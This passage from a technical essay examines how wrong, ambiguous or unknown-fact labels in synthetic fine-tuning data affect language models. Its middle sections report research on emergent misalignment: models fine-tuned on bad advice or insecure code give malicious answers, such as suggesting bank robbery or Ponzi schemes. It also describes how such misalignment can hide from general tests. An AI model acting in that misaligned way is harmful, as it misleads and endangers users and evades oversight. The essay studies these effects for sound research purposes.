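Labels can also understate a rule. An EU regulation on plastics in contact with food originally presented one test as optional, and a correction made it mandatory. When Gracia asked five models about the test without giving them the text, all five answered that it was not mandatory. A label with this answer would understate the requirement, but if the generator had taken the answer from the original text, it would have copied an existing error. The fix would then be to add the correction, because even a careful reading of the original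 would give the same wrong answer.

### Questions with several defensible answers

The question "What is the Medicaid income limit for pregnant women in Ohio?" can have two correct answers, five percentage points apart. Official rules disregard a small part of an applicant's income, and published tables may or may not add this allowance to the limit. Replacing the label with the other number would not help, because the question is ambiguous. Feng avoided the problem by stating in the question which figure was wanted.

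Careful review does not catch every faulty question. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, had experts review 1,042 questions, 93% of which were edited at least once. They then tested 15 models and examined the ten multiple-choice questions that were hardest for the models. One was ambiguous, two depended on a document that the models did not have, and another had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

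Another of the ten asked when criminal law begins to protect a human life, which jurists dispute. Adding a date, a place or a convention makes an ambiguous question answerable, but no added detail will settle a dispute among jurists. Taranukhin and Shwartz use a separate category, "unsettled", for claims on which authorities conflict or no binding authority exists. The best label for such a question describes the dispute, and a label that presents one side as settled law is wrong even if that side later wins.

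### Random and patterned noise

So far the question has been what is wrong with a single label. For a whole dataset, it also matters how the wrong labels are distributed. Let $x$ be a question, $y$ its correct label and $\tilde{y}$ the label in the dataset. In the simplest kind of random noise, the chance of an error is the same for every question:

$$P(\tilde{y} \neq y \mid x) = \varepsilon$$

The wrong labels are also spread evenly over the possible wrong answers. With noise that depends on the example $x$, both the chance of an error and the likely wrong answer vary with $x$.

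Suppose two datasets each have 1,000 labels about the solvent standard, of which 50 are wrong. In the first, a typist mistyped 50 numbers at random. In the second, a generator gave the general limit of 20 ppm for all 50 questions about spray booths, which have their own limits. Both datasets have an error rate of 5%, but in the second, whether a label is wrong depends entirely on whether the question is about spray booths.

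Papers define systematic and random errors differently. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) calls errors systematic if they are consistent and predictable, and random otherwise. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) calls errors systematic if they come from ambiguity in the task, and random if they come from the annotator or model. A generator that always overlooks the spray-booth exception therefore makes systematic errors by the first definition and random errors by the second.

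A generator model's errors tend to depend on the example, partly because its accuracy varies widely between subjects. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) tested three models on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and on its Saudi counterpart. When a question asked directly for the relevant article, the models cited a wrong, nonexistent or repealed one in 0–6% of cases for the GDPR and 60–77% for the Saudi law. The rate over all questions was 20–26%, which is a poor estimate for either law. If one of these models wrote a dataset split evenly between the two laws, most of the wrong citations would be in the examples about the Saudi law.

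Another reason is that a generator applies the same habits and the same prompt to every passage. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a useful way to think about this, although they developed it for human annotators. They split the error that annotator $i$ makes on item $j$ at attempt $t$ into three parts:

$$\epsilon_{ijt} = \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

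Here $\beta_j$ is the difficulty of the item, $\rho_i$ is a stable tendency of the annotator, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ is a passing lapse, for example from tiredness. With many annotators, these tendencies may partly cancel out. If one generator writes the whole dataset, its tendency affects every label, and querying it again averages out only the lapses. In Feng's study, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same answer both times on 93% of the items and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 77%, so lapses occur, but many wrong answers are repeated.

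A single fault in the pipeline can also produce most of the errors. For *X-Coder* (2026), people checked 150 synthetic programming tasks and found that 12.7% had wrong expected outputs for their tests. Of the wrong outputs, 94% were empty because their tasks did not specify an input and output format.

Different models often make the same mistakes, which limits how much a second model helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors coincided.

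The pattern also appears when models assign class names. In *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3-70B label the relationships between words in a set of sentences. About half of its labels were wrong. When the team added random errors at the same rate, about half the labels in every class were wrong, whereas Llama's accuracy varied widely from class to class and its mistakes reflected relationships between the classes. Two other models made similar mistakes.

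### When experts disagree

Experts often disagree about the correct label, though all of the above assumes that someone knows it. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026) asked two legal experts whether passages from French court decisions applied particular articles of the Civil Code without naming them. The two disagreed on 339 of 1,015 pairs of passage and article, and a third expert decided those cases.

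The two readers disagreed partly because one was consistently stricter. One answered yes for 67% of the pairs and the other for 50%, and the third expert sided with the stricter reader in 73.5% of the disputes. Clearer instructions might have removed some of the disagreement. But many disputes concerned passages on the border between stating facts and applying law, which lawyers have long found hard to draw. Floro and colleagues point to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's idea that legal concepts have a settled core and an uncertain edge.

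The one-third rate of disagreement is unusually high because the team selected passages that were likely to fool a model. On a control sample of 100 pairs that a model had rejected, the same two experts disagreed only twice. Labels are least certain in the disputed cases, which accounted for two-thirds of the false positives from the team's best system. A dataset that keeps only the third expert's verdict doesn't record which cases were disputed.

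*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) suggests treating disagreement between annotators as noise if it comes from inattention, mistakes or unclear instructions, and as information if the task requires them to draw on their own beliefs and experience. Fixing the causes of the first kind usually resolves it. Much of the work on this subject concerns tasks that produce the second kind. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets in which people chose between model answers. Annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of these cases. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) is a statistical method that keeps disagreements linked to annotators' backgrounds and removes the rest as noise.

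That approach suits questions of taste or values better than exposure limits, which are the same for every reader. If one engineer answers 50 ppm and another 20 ppm, they may be thinking of different editions, in which case the question needs a date. If one of them has read the wrong row of a table, the disagreement is noise, and correcting the error resolves it.

But suppose two engineers have the same edition of the standard and agree on the facts. People use solvents in a room for thirty hours a week in summer and never in winter, and the threshold for a workshop is ten hours. One engineer counts the room as a workshop all year, and the other counts it as one only in summer. If the standard has no rule for seasonal use, another reading will not settle the matter, and the label should include both interpretations.

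## What wrong labels do to a model

Fine-tuning pushes a model towards every label, true or false. A model trained on 20% wrong labels can give far fewer or far more than 20% wrong answers, because errors partly cancel out when they are scattered but not when they agree with one another. Some wrong answers in the training data also change how the model behaves on subjects the data never mentioned.

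### When the right answer survives

Take a task with two classes, such as deciding whether a room is a workshop, and suppose a faulty script flips each label at random with probability $r$. Among many rooms of the same kind, a share $1-r$ of the labels is then right and a share $r$ is wrong. Since the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match these shares, its most likely answer is right as long as

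$$1 - r > r, \quad \text{that is,} \quad r < \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

At $r = 0.4$ the model gives the right class a probability of only 0.6, but it is never wrong if it always picks the more likely class.

Questions with many possible answers tolerate even more random noise. If the errors are spread evenly over $k$ wrong answers, each gets a share of $r/k$, and the right answer is still the most common as long as $r < k/(k+1)$. With nine equally common wrong numbers, almost 90% of the labels could be wrong and the right number would still be the most common.

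A generator model's errors are rarely so even. Suppose a dataset asks for the limit in the solvent standard in ten different phrasings. Seven of the labels give the outdated 50 ppm and three give the current 20 ppm. If the model treats the ten as one question and gives the outdated limit a probability of $q$, the average loss is

$$L(q) = -0.7 \ln q - 0.3 \ln (1-q).$$

The slope, $-0.7/q + 0.3/(1-q)$, is zero at $q = 0.7$, where the loss is 0.61, compared with 0.76 at $q = 0.9$ and 0.95 at $q = 0.3$. A model that samples its answers will give the outdated limit 70% of the time, and one that always picks the most likely answer will give it every time.

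Where label errors concentrate matters more than the overall error rate. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 questions, each phrased ten ways. If three of the ten labels are wrong for every question, 30% of the dataset is wrong, but the model's most likely answer is still right for all 1,000 questions. If seven of the ten are wrong for 50 questions about spray booths and every other label is right, only 3.5% of the dataset is wrong, but the model gets all 50 of those questions wrong.

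Rephrasing each question and reusing its answer, as Fedora Copr did, concentrates wrong labels further. A wrong answer becomes the label for every phrasing of the question, leaving no correct label to offset it.

In practice, training does not necessarily reach the minimum of the loss. *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (2026) describes cases where a base model is confident in a wrong answer and fine-tuning on the right one corrects it only slowly or unstably. The same resistance to change could keep a few wrong labels from overwriting a correct answer. This protection probably depends on how firmly the model has learned the fact, and models tend to have learned little about obscure clauses.

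The arithmetic also treats each question separately, while a real model uses the same parameters for all questions. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether sharing parameters favours correct answers by training small models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only matched frequencies would give the correct solution half of the probability. At 86 million parameters, the correct solution got 59% when the errors were random, but 49% when a single false rule had produced all the errors for a type of problem.

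Krestnikov ran two experiments to test one possible explanation for this pattern, and neither supported it. The explanation was that a model can learn the correct method once and reuse it but has to memorise each random error separately, while a consistent false rule would be as reusable as the true one. The pattern also has exceptions. Models below 86 million parameters showed no preference for correct solutions, and models slightly favoured the correct rule over one false rule of a different design. The models were also tiny and had no prior knowledge, so the experiment is only a rough guide to fine-tuning.

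A common way to measure resistance to noise is to compare the probability a model gives the correct solution with the probability it gives the one wrong solution in the training data. A model can favor the correct solution in nearly every such comparison and still often give wrong answers, because it can spread the rest of its probability over many other wrong solutions. When Krestnikov made this comparison, the correct solution had the higher probability in 87% of cases, but much of that lead came from this spreading.

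Large models also repeat errors common in their training text, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out, although later training reduces some, such as popular misconceptions.

### Experiments with random errors

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) tested three models on data with 20%, 30% and 40% of the examples corrupted. For sentiment classification, the team swapped positive and negative labels on restaurant and shop reviews. For question answering, where the model has to find the answer in a given passage, they replaced the right answer with a random one from another question. The table gives accuracy for sentiment and F1 for question answering, which here measures word overlap with the right answer.

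| Task and model | No wrong labels | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Sentiment, Qwen2-0.5B | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Sentiment, Llama-2-7B | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |
| Questions, GPT-2 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 |
| Questions, Qwen2-0.5B | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 |
| Questions, Llama-2-7B | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 |

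Errors in the inputs did little harm by comparison. When the team added typing errors to about a tenth of the words in a review, Qwen2's sentiment accuracy stayed at 94% at every corruption rate. The model can usually still interpret a misspelt review, but a flipped label contains no sign that it is wrong.

A noise rate below one half makes recovery possible but doesn't guarantee it, so Qwen2's fall to 57.7%, not far above guessing, at 40% noise doesn't contradict the arithmetic. The arithmetic applies to a model that has seen many labels for the same question and has reached the minimum of the loss. In a set of reviews, nearly every text occurs once, so the model has to recognise that different reviews belong together, and it can instead memorise each flipped label. With labels split 60 to 40, the right answer's lead is also small enough for modest training errors to erase.

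The Llama-2 results are too uneven to show a trend. Its sentiment accuracy was higher with 30% wrong labels than with none. Its question-answering score fell to 52.2 with 30% wrong labels, then recovered to 73.9 with 40%, although the additional wrong labels are unlikely to have helped. At least one of these runs was probably unrepresentative. The team repeated the Llama-2 training with other random seeds only for sentiment with 40% wrong labels.

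The models are also old and small. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and has 124 million parameters in the version tested, Qwen2-0.5B has half a billion, and Llama-2 came out in 2023. The kind of error tested is a more serious limitation for synthetic domain data. An answer taken from an unrelated question is usually absurd, and such errors need not follow a pattern. A generator that reads the wrong row of a table produces plausible wrong answers and may make the same mistake every time. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise* cites a 2022 finding by Zhu and colleagues that BERT, an older language model, performed well under artificial label noise but much worse under realistic noise that depended on the example.

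A model trained on labels with missing facts can learn to leave facts out. Rogulsky, Popovic and Färber (2024), in *The Effects of Hallucinations in Synthetic Training Data for Relation Extraction*, studied models that list the facts stated in a text. They deleted one fact from the label of every training example that had at least two, which removed 28% of all the listed facts, and left the texts unchanged. The trained model found 74% of the facts in new texts, compared with 93% with the original labels. The accuracy of the facts it did list fell only from 93% to 91%.

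Recall fell further, from 69% to 30%, between two versions of a dataset of longer documents when the labels contained less than half as many facts. The versions also differed in other ways, so the sentence-level result is better evidence of the effect of missing facts. Extra statements in the texts had little effect if they were of a kind the model did not have to list. Similarly, a domain model trained on labels that repeatedly state general limits without their exceptions will learn to omit the exceptions, even if every sentence in those labels is true.

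### How much wrong data GPT-4o tolerated

In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) set out to find what share of errors in fine-tuning data is harmless, which would help a team decide how much to spend on checking its data. They used GPT-4o, a much more capable model than the three above, and fine-tuned it on sets of 6,000 examples in code, finance, health and law, with 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the answers correct. In every field except code, they ran separate versions with obvious and subtle errors. A judge model graded the results on 100 generated questions per field, and other tests measured how often the models gave harmful answers to general questions.

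The paper contradicts itself on its main finding. The abstract says that 10–25% incorrect data will "dramatically degrade domain performance and not moral alignment". The conclusion says that both performance and safety drop dramatically at just 10%. But the results section calls the effects of 10–25% incorrect data insignificant for both. It says performance in finance, health and law rises sharply between 10% and 25% correct data and then levels off, which would mean that the worst damage occurs only when more than three-quarters of the answers are wrong.

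The comparison with fully correct data is also flawed, because the "100% correct" point in the graphs is GPT-4o without any fine-tuning. The team never trained a model on 6,000 correct answers. If the untuned model beats one trained on 90% correct answers, the cause may be the incorrect 10%, but it may also be the fine-tuning itself, for instance if the training answers were shorter or less careful than the ones GPT-4o already gave. Separating the two would take one more training run per field, on only correct answers.

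The source of the correctness labels is also unclear. The methods section attributes them to three expert annotators, but the limitations section says the experiments rely on labels provided by OpenAI.

Two of the three authors work for Invisible Technologies, which supplies training data to AI developers and so benefits commercially if customers believe bad data harms models. This is a reason to give more weight to the results section, which reports a milder effect than the abstract and conclusion, but not to dismiss the measurements.

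Even a clean version of this experiment would answer only part of the question. The untuned GPT-4o already answered 96–100% of the domain questions correctly, so the test measured whether fine-tuning reduced that accuracy. It did not check whether the model repeated specific errors from the training data. A model could keep a high score on 100 general health questions and still repeat every false dosage it had learned.

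### Wrong reasoning that still teaches

Several teams have found that wrong answers do little harm when the training examples show how to solve problems. The labels are long reasoning traces, in which a model tries an approach, checks it, goes back and tries another before giving its final answer.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 maths traces that ended in the right answer, and separately on about as many that ended in a wrong one. The model's average score on four maths tests rose from 56.7% before training to 66.3% with the correct traces and 63.1% with the wrong ones. Most of the difference between the two results comes from one test, AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. The model solved 12 of them after training on correct traces and 9 after training on wrong ones.

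The team then damaged the correct traces. Replacing 70% of the digits with random ones still left an average score of 62.0%. Shuffling all the reasoning steps lowered it to 56.1%, about where it had started, and inserting unrelated steps throughout lowered it to 44.5%. Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of the reasoning matters more than its content, although replacing every digit cut the score to 2.7%.

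Filtering out wrong answers may not be worth the effort in such datasets. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, had a model write 63,200 answers to maths problems and compared ways of choosing half of them for training. Training on answers that a GPT model had verified gave an average score of 40.0% on tests of maths, code and science. A random half gave 41.6%, and the full set gave 41.9%. The best filters for code and science answers also did not clearly beat training on everything. The team therefore did not filter answers for its final dataset of 1.2 million examples.

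One reason may be that filters remove the hardest problems. *Hint Tuning* (2026) compared training on 1,000 unfiltered traces with training on only the 421 that had correct answers. The model trained on the full set scored 50.0% against 43.3% on one maths competition and 53.3% against 33.3% on another. But the full set was more than twice as large, so the result does not show that the wrong traces helped. The filter had mostly removed long attempts at difficult problems, which may be the most useful examples of how to approach them.

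None of this necessarily applies to facts. A trace that ends in a wrong answer may contain thousands of tokens of sensible work, with only a few tokens for the answer itself. The model is then tested on new problems, so it never needs that answer again, but it does need the habits of breaking a problem down and checking each step.

If a label reads "The limit is 50 ppm" and the number is wrong, the wrong number is all the label teaches. Users will ask for that same limit, and the model cannot work out the right one by reasoning if it does not already have it. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the closest match to factual labels is the version with every digit replaced, which left the model almost useless.

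The effect of wrong labels also depends on the training method. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each problem and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a wrong label can mislead such training only if the model sometimes produces that wrong answer. If it never does, no attempt earns a reward and the model learns nothing from the example. These unreachable labels still reduce the gain from training. A small model trained on 800 maths problems averaged 44.5% on six tests when 10% of the labels were unreachable and 36.1% when 50% were, both well above the 24.8% it had scored before training.

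Supervised fine-tuning offers no such protection, since it pushes hardest towards the labels that the model finds least likely.

### Emergent misalignment from wrong advice

The damage can also spread beyond the subject of the training data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes and not mention them. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

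*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested whether plain bad advice has the same effect. It covered eight fields: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, maths and science. For each field, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 user questions and three sets of answers, one correct, one obviously wrong and one subtly wrong. The obviously wrong answers were often cartoonish, such as telling someone never to see a doctor. The subtly wrong ones had more technical detail and were harder to spot.

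The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set and gave the resulting models 44 unrelated prompts. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. In every field, training on wrong advice produced misaligned models and training on correct advice did not. For example, the model trained on bad advice about cars suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money.

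Subtle errors led to slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, but the difference may come partly from the scoring. Models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd or satirical answers, which the team classed as incoherent and did not count as misaligned. If the difference is real, it is a problem for data checking, because subtle errors are the ones reviewers miss.

Wang and colleagues also varied the share of wrong answers while keeping the total at 6,000. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the answers were subtly wrong health advice, or once 75% were insecure code. The team does not treat these shares as safe limits, because planted examples can change a model's behaviour at much lower shares. Ouyang and colleagues used the same model and number of examples, but harmful answers became noticeable only beyond 75% wrong data in finance, health and law, and not at all in code. The two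 teams used different data and graders, so neither team's figures can serve as a general threshold.

Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many personas from its pre-training text, including villains and people who give bad advice as a joke. Fine-tuning on wrong answers lowers the loss by making such a persona more prominent, since that persona would be likely to give those answers. The persona's other habits then appear on other subjects, which would explain why training on bad advice about cars leads a model to suggest bank robbery.

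The team looked for evidence with a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into many patterns called features. One feature, which responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, became more active in all the misaligned models. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature in the original GPT-4o made the model give misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models made such answers less frequent. These interventions are much better evidence than a correlation, although several other features, many linked to sarcasm, had similar effects.

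Strengthening the toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, so a model can become malicious without becoming less accurate, and presumably the reverse is also true. The feature also became more active when only 5% of the training data was wrong, while the misalignment score for the model's answers was still zero.

### False answers that harm nobody

The OpenAI datasets contained deliberately bad and often dangerous advice, so a dataset builder whose generator has misread a few tables might reasonably see little relevance in them. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested harmless false answers in school maths, trivia, cooking and sport.

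Researchers had Qwen3.6-27B write wrong answers and then rewrite them to be even more wrong, and sorted the results into five levels. At the mildest level, a trivia answer might place the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and at the most extreme, it might say the tower floats in the Gulf of Mexico. They fine-tuned the model on each level separately. When the training answers were in maths, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the most extreme, with little loss of general ability.

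The team argues that misalignment depended on how strongly the model disbelieved its training answers. They measured belief as the probability the model gave to a wrong answer, before fine-tuning, when choosing between it and the correct one. The lower this probability, the more misaligned the model became, with a correlation above 0.8 in every field on one set of test questions and above 0.7 on another. After fine-tuning, the models wrote the false answers but still gave the true ones more probability in multiple-choice questions. The team suspects that this inconsistency causes the misalignment.

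This seems to conflict with the OpenAI finding that subtle errors did slightly more damage than obvious ones. But an error that is subtle to a human reader may be obvious to the model. GPT-4o wrote the subtly wrong advice itself, on request, so those answers may well have been about as clearly false to the model as the cartoonish ones. The scoring of absurd answers and the difference between harmful and harmless content could also have contributed to the discrepancy.

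To get closer to ordinary practice, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues changed one fact at a time, using 12 recent events that the model was confident about. They created two kinds of training data for each false version. For the first, they told the model to state the false version and never admit that it was false. For the second, they described a world in which the false version was true, including its consequences. They removed these instructions before training, leaving only the questions and answers. The second kind of data caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, and models trained on it came closer to believing the false version. This supports the idea that belief plays a role, although the two kinds of data also differed in wording.

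Common safety filters would not have caught either kind, because they are built to detect harmful content and a false sports result contains none. The filter model Llama Guard flagged at most 2.2% of the examples in any of these datasets, and a judge model flagged at most 1.2%. Both flagged at least 76% of deliberately harmful medical and financial advice.

If misalignment depends on whether a label conflicts with what the model believes, different kinds of wrong label carry different risks. The invented rule that workshops with open doors are exempt from the solvent limit agrees with what the base model already believes, so training on it should cause little misalignment, though the model will still misinform people. A garbled table that gives a limit of 50,000 ppm is more likely to conflict with what the model knows. But nearly all the answers in these experiments were false, and the team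 did not test a large, mostly correct dataset with a few such errors.

A correct label can also contradict what the model has learned. If the model confidently gives the limit as 50 ppm, a label with the new limit of 20 ppm contradicts it just as a false label would. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues raise this concern about updating models, but every contradicting fact in their experiments was false, so it remains unknown whether true updates cause misalignment.

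### Replications and doubts

Other teams have reproduced emergent misalignment, but not in every model. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), all four models tested became misaligned, whether they were fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the original result with insecure code in GPT-4o, but found a consistent effect in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters.

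The type of data probably explains much of this difference. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues in which Qwen3-32B gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time after training on bad medical advice and never after training on insecure code. Bad advice is closer to the behaviour the tests measure. Results from insecure code, which usually fails to misalign medium-sized models, are therefore little reassurance to a team building a model of that size for medicine or law.

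Schreiber and Goldstein also found that misalignment appeared late in training. In the models that became misaligned, stopping early avoided it while keeping, on average, 93% of what the model had learned about the task, and they recommend early stopping as a practical remedy. But the task was writing insecure code, so those models had still learned most of what was wrong with the data. The same would be true of a model trained on outdated limits. Early stopping may keep the damage from spreading to other subjects, but the model still learns many of the false answers.

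Another proposed remedy is to train the model on a small amount of good data. Wang and colleagues found that about 120 examples of secure code removed almost all the misalignment from a model trained on insecure code, and that correct health advice worked nearly as well. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first saw a more striking result with financial advice. About 40 examples of safe advice realigned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and further training on risky advice then failed to misalign it again.

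They then noticed that their safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. Part of the apparent recovery may therefore have been a change in style. The experiment shows that a realignment test needs training answers of similar length, but it covers one model and mainly one subject, and it doesn't show that the OpenAI result has the same flaw.

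The rates depend heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues reported about 20% misaligned answers on eight questions they had selected because the answers were interesting, but Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) criticises the field for still relying on a small set of open questions and a single overall rate. It proposes measuring eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately and comparing each model with one trained on matching harmless data. Separate measurements are useful because models trained on insecure code tend to seek control or violate privacy, while those trained on wrong advice tend to give users harmful recommendations.

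General questions can also miss misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues describe an experiment by Dubiński and colleagues (2026) in which diluting bad data with good data, or training on good data afterwards, hid the misalignment from general tests. The misalignment still appeared on prompts that resembled the original training data. Users of a domain model will send prompts like these. Tests of a model trained on partly wrong safety advice should therefore include questions about workshops and solvents, written in the style of its training data, as well as general questions such as what it would do if it ruled the world.

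## Correct answers the model did not know

Removing every wrong label from a dataset would not make it harmless. A correct label, such as one with the 2025 limit of 20 ppm, can still state a fact that is unknown to the base model, and several teams have found that training on unknown facts makes models give wrong answers to questions they used to get right. The argument has three premises:

- Domain datasets contain facts that the base model lacks.
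- Training rewards the model for stating those facts.
- Learning to state them makes the model worse on other facts.

If all three hold, a team can damage its model with a dataset that contains no errors at all.

### How much of a dataset is new to the model

Most research on this question uses the 170-answer test that Gekhman and colleagues devised. The test identifies facts a model does not know. It also grades how well the model knows the rest, mainly by the model's most likely answer to each of the ten prompts. The table gives the results for PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model from 2023.

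| Category | Which answers were correct | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All ten of the most likely answers | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some of the ten, but not all | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | None of the ten, but at least one sampled answer | 17% |
| Unknown | None of the 170 | 36% |

For example, the fact that Punta Gorda is the capital of Toledo District counts as MaybeKnown, because the model's most likely answer was Punta Gorda with some prompts and Belmopan with others.

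The share of Unknown facts depends heavily on the kind of fact. It was 5% for questions about which country a place is in and 53% for questions about where a person was born. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) ran the test on two newer open models with about 169,000 questions and found that 42% of the facts were Unknown to Qwen2-7B and 40% to LLaMA3-8B. Becker and colleagues found about half that share in a general instruction dataset, even with their stricter test, probably because everyday requests need fewer obscure facts.

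None of these studies ran the test on a standard or a manual. The share of unknown facts in such documents probably varies just as much, since models that rarely cite the wrong article of the GDPR usually cite the wrong article of its Saudi counterpart. Teams also often train a small model on answers from a larger one that knows more, and *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis* (Wee and Baghdadi, 2024) identifies this as another source of unknown facts.

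The categories are estimates. Gekhman and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the recorded answer exactly. When they read 100 of the answers that failed this check, ten were paraphrases of the recorded answer or gave it at a different level of detail. But none of their fine-tuned models could answer more than about 3% of the Unknown test questions, so most of those facts were probably new to the model. The middle categories are less stable. When Li and colleagues tested the same model twice without training it in between, about a fifth of the MaybeKnown facts changed category.

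### New facts take longer to learn

The loss pushes hardest towards answers to which the model gives a low probability, so it pushes at least as hard towards unknown facts as towards known ones. Models still learn the unknown facts much more slowly. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on both kinds. After three epochs, or passes through the data, the model correctly answered more than 95% of the known training questions but only about half of the unknown ones. It needed about 20 epochs to pass 95% on the unknown questions.

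A likely reason is that known examples all train the same behavior. The model already associates Paris with France and only has to learn to follow the question with a short answer, so each example helps it learn the others. Unknown examples share only this format, so the model has to learn each fact separately.

Because models learn unknown facts slowly, a model trained briefly may see many of them and learn few. The argument does not establish whether that model would then do worse on other facts.

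### What happens to facts the model already knew

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on sets of 6,142 short questions, in which the share of Unknown facts ranged from none to all. They trained for 50 epochs, by which time the model reproduced every training answer. The test questions were about other people, places and works, so the model could not learn their answers from the training set. A drop in test accuracy therefore meant that the model had become worse at using knowledge it had before fine-tuning.

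Models were less accurate when their training set contained more Unknown facts. But such a set also contains fewer known facts, so the team trained further models on the known examples alone. Dropping the Unknown examples made almost no difference at the point in training where accuracy peaked, but a large difference after 50 epochs. By then, the models trained only on known examples had barely declined, while the others had lost more accuracy the more Unknown facts they had learned.

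A linear regression on the results after each epoch sums up the pattern:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the number of training examples, and $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and Unknown examples the model has learned to answer so far. For a training set that is half known and half Unknown, the predicted accuracy is $36.9 + 7.3 \times 0.5$, or about 40.6%, when the model has learned only the known half. It drops by $8.3 \times 0.5$ points to 36.4% once the model has learned the Unknown half too.

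The scores on such a set were 43.0% at the peak and 38.8% after 50 epochs. Both are more than two points above the predictions, but the 4.2-point drop is almost exactly as predicted. The regression alone cannot prove that the Unknown facts lower accuracy, because a model that has learned more of them has also trained for longer. The models trained only on known examples are better evidence, since they trained for as many epochs and lost little accuracy.

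Some losses can be much larger than the four-point average. The table shows results for models the team trained on a single category of fact or on the natural mix of all four.

| Training facts | All test questions, at peak | All test questions, after 50 epochs | MaybeKnown questions, at peak | HighlyKnown questions, after 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% | 60.1% | 98.4% |
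| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% | 69.9% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% | 59.2% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 52.9% | 55.8% |
| Natural mix | 43.5% | 41.8% | 67.6% | 95.5% |

Before fine-tuning, the model's most likely answer to each HighlyKnown question was correct with every prompt. After 50 epochs of fine-tuning on Unknown facts, the model got 55.8% of these questions right.

Fine-tuning on MaybeKnown facts worked better than fine-tuning on HighlyKnown ones. Accuracy on other MaybeKnown questions was almost ten points higher, and accuracy on HighlyKnown questions was barely lower. Presumably a model trained only on facts it always gets right learns little about retrieving the ones it sometimes misses. A team that filters its data for familiarity should therefore keep facts the model only sometimes gets right.

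Li and colleagues confirmed the benefit on newer models. Training only on MaybeKnown facts raised test accuracy from 29.9% to 33.0% for Qwen2-7B and from 31.6% to 39.2% for LLaMA3-8B. But 9% of the facts originally HighlyKnown to Qwen2-7B dropped to WeaklyKnown or Unknown, compared with 1% for LLaMA3-8B. No fact dropped that far when the team repeated the test without training, so the drops are unlikely to be due to chance. Fine-tuning can evidently weaken or erase some firm knowledge even when the data contains no Unknown facts.

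### When to stop training

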